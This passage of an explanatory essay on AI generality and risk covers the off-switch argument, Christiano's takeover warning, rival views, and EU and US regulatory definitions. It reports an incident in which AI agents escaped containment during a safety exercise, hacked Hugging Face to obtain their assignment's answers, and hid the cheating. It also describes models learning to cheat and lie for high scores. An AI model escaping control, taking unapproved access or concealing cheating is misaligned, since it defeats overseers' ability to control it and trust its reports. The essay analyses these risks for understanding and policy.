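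value of waiting = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18

The robot expects a better result if it waits, so it has a reason not to disable the off switch. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner often decides badly. Nobody has yet shown how to train a leading language model to be reliably uncertain in this way.

A 2026 incident gave the argument a real example. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their instructions. The goal was trivial, but the agents pursued it by means nobody had approved. The attack depended mostly on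 one skill, hacking, and on the freedom to act for a long time, so it is better evidence about autonomy than about breadth.

### Unwanted skills and untestable uses

Developers cannot pick a model's skills one by one during pretraining. A model that can find and repair mistakes in a program can also find mistakes that an attacker could exploit, because both tasks start with the same search. This premise requires only that skills transfer between closely related tasks. The experiments on mathematics, logic and programming showed that transfer is uneven, which makes it harder to predict which unwanted skills will appear.

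General systems are hard to test because they can fail in many different ways, not only because they accept so many inputs. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to test them all, but the worst thing a chess program can do in any of them is lose the game. A general assistant may receive a request for a poem, a tax return or a laboratory procedure, and each can go wrong in its own way. Testers can sample its behaviour, but they can't be sure that their sample includes the dangerous cases. Faster progress makes this worse. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that new abilities could arrive faster than people can measure them and develop safety measures.

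### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training on human feedback used for ChatGPT, combined several of these premises in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the American military.

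He argues that training rewards high scores and so produces models that seek them, increasingly by cheating and lying. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. He argues that AI research then speeds up as AI takes over more of it, and that within about four years billions of systems could outperform the best people at everything. According to the lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two escalations: treating people as obstacles and aiming to take over completely.

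Christiano told reporters in October that such incidents had caused only very small harms, but that very powerful systems trained on "a broader distribution of tasks" might cause permanent ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. A model that has learned to seek high scores only in programming exercises might cheat only in programming, but a model trained to seek them in every kind of work might cheat in all of it.

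Christiano has no quantitative model and calls any number he gives a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, since he does not expect them to go that fast. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A "high" risk may therefore still be much less likely than not.

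Much of his urgency comes from an analogy with mathematics, where he says AI made more progress in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, though it also attracts more investment, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A proof is also easy to check, whereas evaluating a new training method may take an expensive run. The analogy is therefore stronger evidence that AI research could suddenly accelerate than it is for any particular date.

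He also cited new evidence on how widely AI can replace people, from a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. The test appears to be the Remote Labor Index. He put AI's success rate at around 40%, up from less than 2% a year earlier. The rate was 16.1% in July. AI still fails at most of the jobs, but its success rate is rising much faster than before.

The replacement of human workers matters to the risk argument even if no AI system ever resists human control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do all the work, that reason weakens. A narrow program that replaces translators doesn't have this effect, because people can still do other jobs.

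### Many services in place of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could have broad ability without being a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. One of these services would develop new AI, so when someone had a task that no existing system could do, it would produce a system that could.

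The whole collection would be general, since it could learn to do any task for which there was demand. No part would need its own long-term goal. A translation service, for example, would stop when it finished the document, and would not need to acquire money or prevent people from switching it off. Drexler accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but he expected this to happen across many teams and tools, with people choosing what to build, rather than inside one system that rewrites itself.

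The usual reply is that agents will win the competition. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that a system that can act will outperform one that only advises, because it can choose which information to collect, try things out, learn from the results, and proceed without waiting for a person to approve each step. Another difficulty is that bounded services can add up to an agent. If an operator connects planning, coding and payment services and runs them in a loop, the combination can pursue a goal for weeks, even though each service handles only one request at a time.

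Products in 2026 fit neither picture exactly. Developers divide large jobs among many subagents with limited assignments, much as Drexler expected. But the subagents are usually copies of one general model, and each can do far more than its assignment requires. Their limits therefore come from the instructions and the software around the model, and an error or a determined user can remove them. Drexler's design is safer to the extent that operators keep those limits in place.

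### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the risk argument. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The last two are slow. For example, a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before a new method makes much difference.

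Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is becoming more general. Their "ladder of generality" describes the history of computing as a series of steps, each of which reduced the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. But they deny that greater generality automatically gives a system power over people, because power also depends on access to money, machinery and institutions, which people can withhold. They also doubt that intelligence helps without limit. A machine can be far better than any person at chess, but they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

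In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer the paperclip argument by saying that a system so literal-minded would fail long before it became dangerous. An organisation would try it on small jobs first, and wouldn't give it control of anything important unless it did well on those. On misuse, they point out that a model asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the user is a business or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen other defences, such as email filters, than depend on the model to refuse.

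The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that people can withhold access, since the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Good behaviour on small jobs is also less reassuring for models that learn to cheat without getting caught. The point about adoption has held up better, since the wider economy has changed far less than the models' abilities. Much of the dispute is about whether organisations would have to adopt a dangerous system before it could do harm. Automated AI research takes place inside a few companies that have already adopted it, so slow adoption by hospitals and schools does little to delay the risk it poses.

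### Harm from narrow systems

Narrow systems can also do great harm. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's drug-design program in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The program normally penalised toxic molecules. When they changed its scoring to reward toxicity, it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be more poisonous. They did not make any of the molecules.

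Epoch AI found in 2025 that only 3% of 375 biological AI models had any safeguards. Autonomous weapons can also be dangerous without being general, since a program that only recognises and attacks targets can kill people. Russell has campaigned against them for years. He also argues that the narrow programs that choose social media posts make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable, which makes it easier to keep them clicking.

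These cases show that AI need not be general to cause a catastrophe, but they do little to weaken the risk argument. Urbina's program still needed chemists to understand its output and a laboratory to make the substances. The greatest danger may come from combining such a tool with a general model, which might explain the output, suggest suppliers and help when a reaction fails, and so could let many more people use the tool.

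### Limiting breadth or its combination with autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Many current systems don't have all three. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at one task but has no autonomy, and a driverless car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would permit strong systems with one or two of these traits, under rules that become stricter with each, but would bar companies from building systems with all three until somebody can show how to control them.

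Under Aguirre's proposal, companies would report how much computing power they use, and governments would cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers of systems with all three traits would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and regulators would require evidence of safety in proportion to the risk. Aguirre has since become more alarmed, telling CityNews that having AI take over its own development is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

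The obvious objection to Aguirre's limits is that users want systems that act. Someone planning a trip would rather have the tickets than a list of suggested trains, and a company that sells only advice would lose customers to one that sells finished work. The large developers already describe their products this way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The limits would therefore be costly, and companies would try to avoid them, but demand for these systems is no evidence that the combination is safe.

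One compromise is to allow agents but require a person to approve serious steps, such as a large payment. This depends on people knowing when to step in, and in a study cited by Lassiter and Bent, some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. The law would also need a workable definition. Lassiter and Bent find that the term "agent" has no standard meaning, and they treat autonomy as one of five separate dimensions of an agent. A rule against "autonomous" systems would therefore lead to the same disputes as a rule against "general" ones.

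### The European line: general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes generality a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

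The definition does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission gave a rough test in its guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says, for example, that a model that only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training passed that threshold.

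The Act adds a second threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can place a smaller model in this class if its abilities or reach justify it.

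A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token in training, the network performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the weights. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is enough for it to count as general-purpose but far too little for the presumption of systemic risk. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and would pass both thresholds. Aguirre's cap is 100 times the higher threshold.

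The computing power used to train a model is easy to count before anyone has tested the model, which makes it convenient for a law. But it is only a rough guide to how general or dangerous the model is. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of the dangerous models over time.

The Act also regulates narrow systems, many of which it classifies by use. A program that only ranks job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the targeting program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise limits its scope to general-purpose AI and to new risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. This makes a large subject manageable, but it means the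 report does not cover every danger AI poses.

### The American proposal: single traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It is not law, but it shows how much can depend on a few words in a definition. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system as good as an ordinary professional in many fields might meet that definition, so it covered much of what others call AGI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by 23 September the sponsors were describing AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", which is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.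 Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow.

The bill's list of "precursor" traits is much broader than either definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said that the bill would halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons.

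These are single skills, so the bill's strictest practical test has little to do with breadth. This fits Good's argument, in which skill at designing AI is enough. Reason objects that the traits would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors say in their own press release that models can hack computers and automate research. The objection is strong as a reading of the text. The sponsors want to pause advanced development now, so they partly intend to cover current models, but a ban on possessing them goes well beyond a pause. Reason adds that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

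The pause itself would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The European Union uses the same number to trigger extra duties. The two laws would therefore treat the same systems quite differently:

| System | Training operations | EU AI Act | US bill, if it became law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Below the threshold for the pause |
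| Language model with 400 billion weights | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Paused, and banned if it has a precursor trait |
| Program that only plays chess | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Below the threshold for the pause |
| Program that only automates AI research | 10²⁴ | Probably not general-purpose | Banned, because of a precursor trait |

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress in which it was introduced. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Casar now wants the new Congress to consider a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI.
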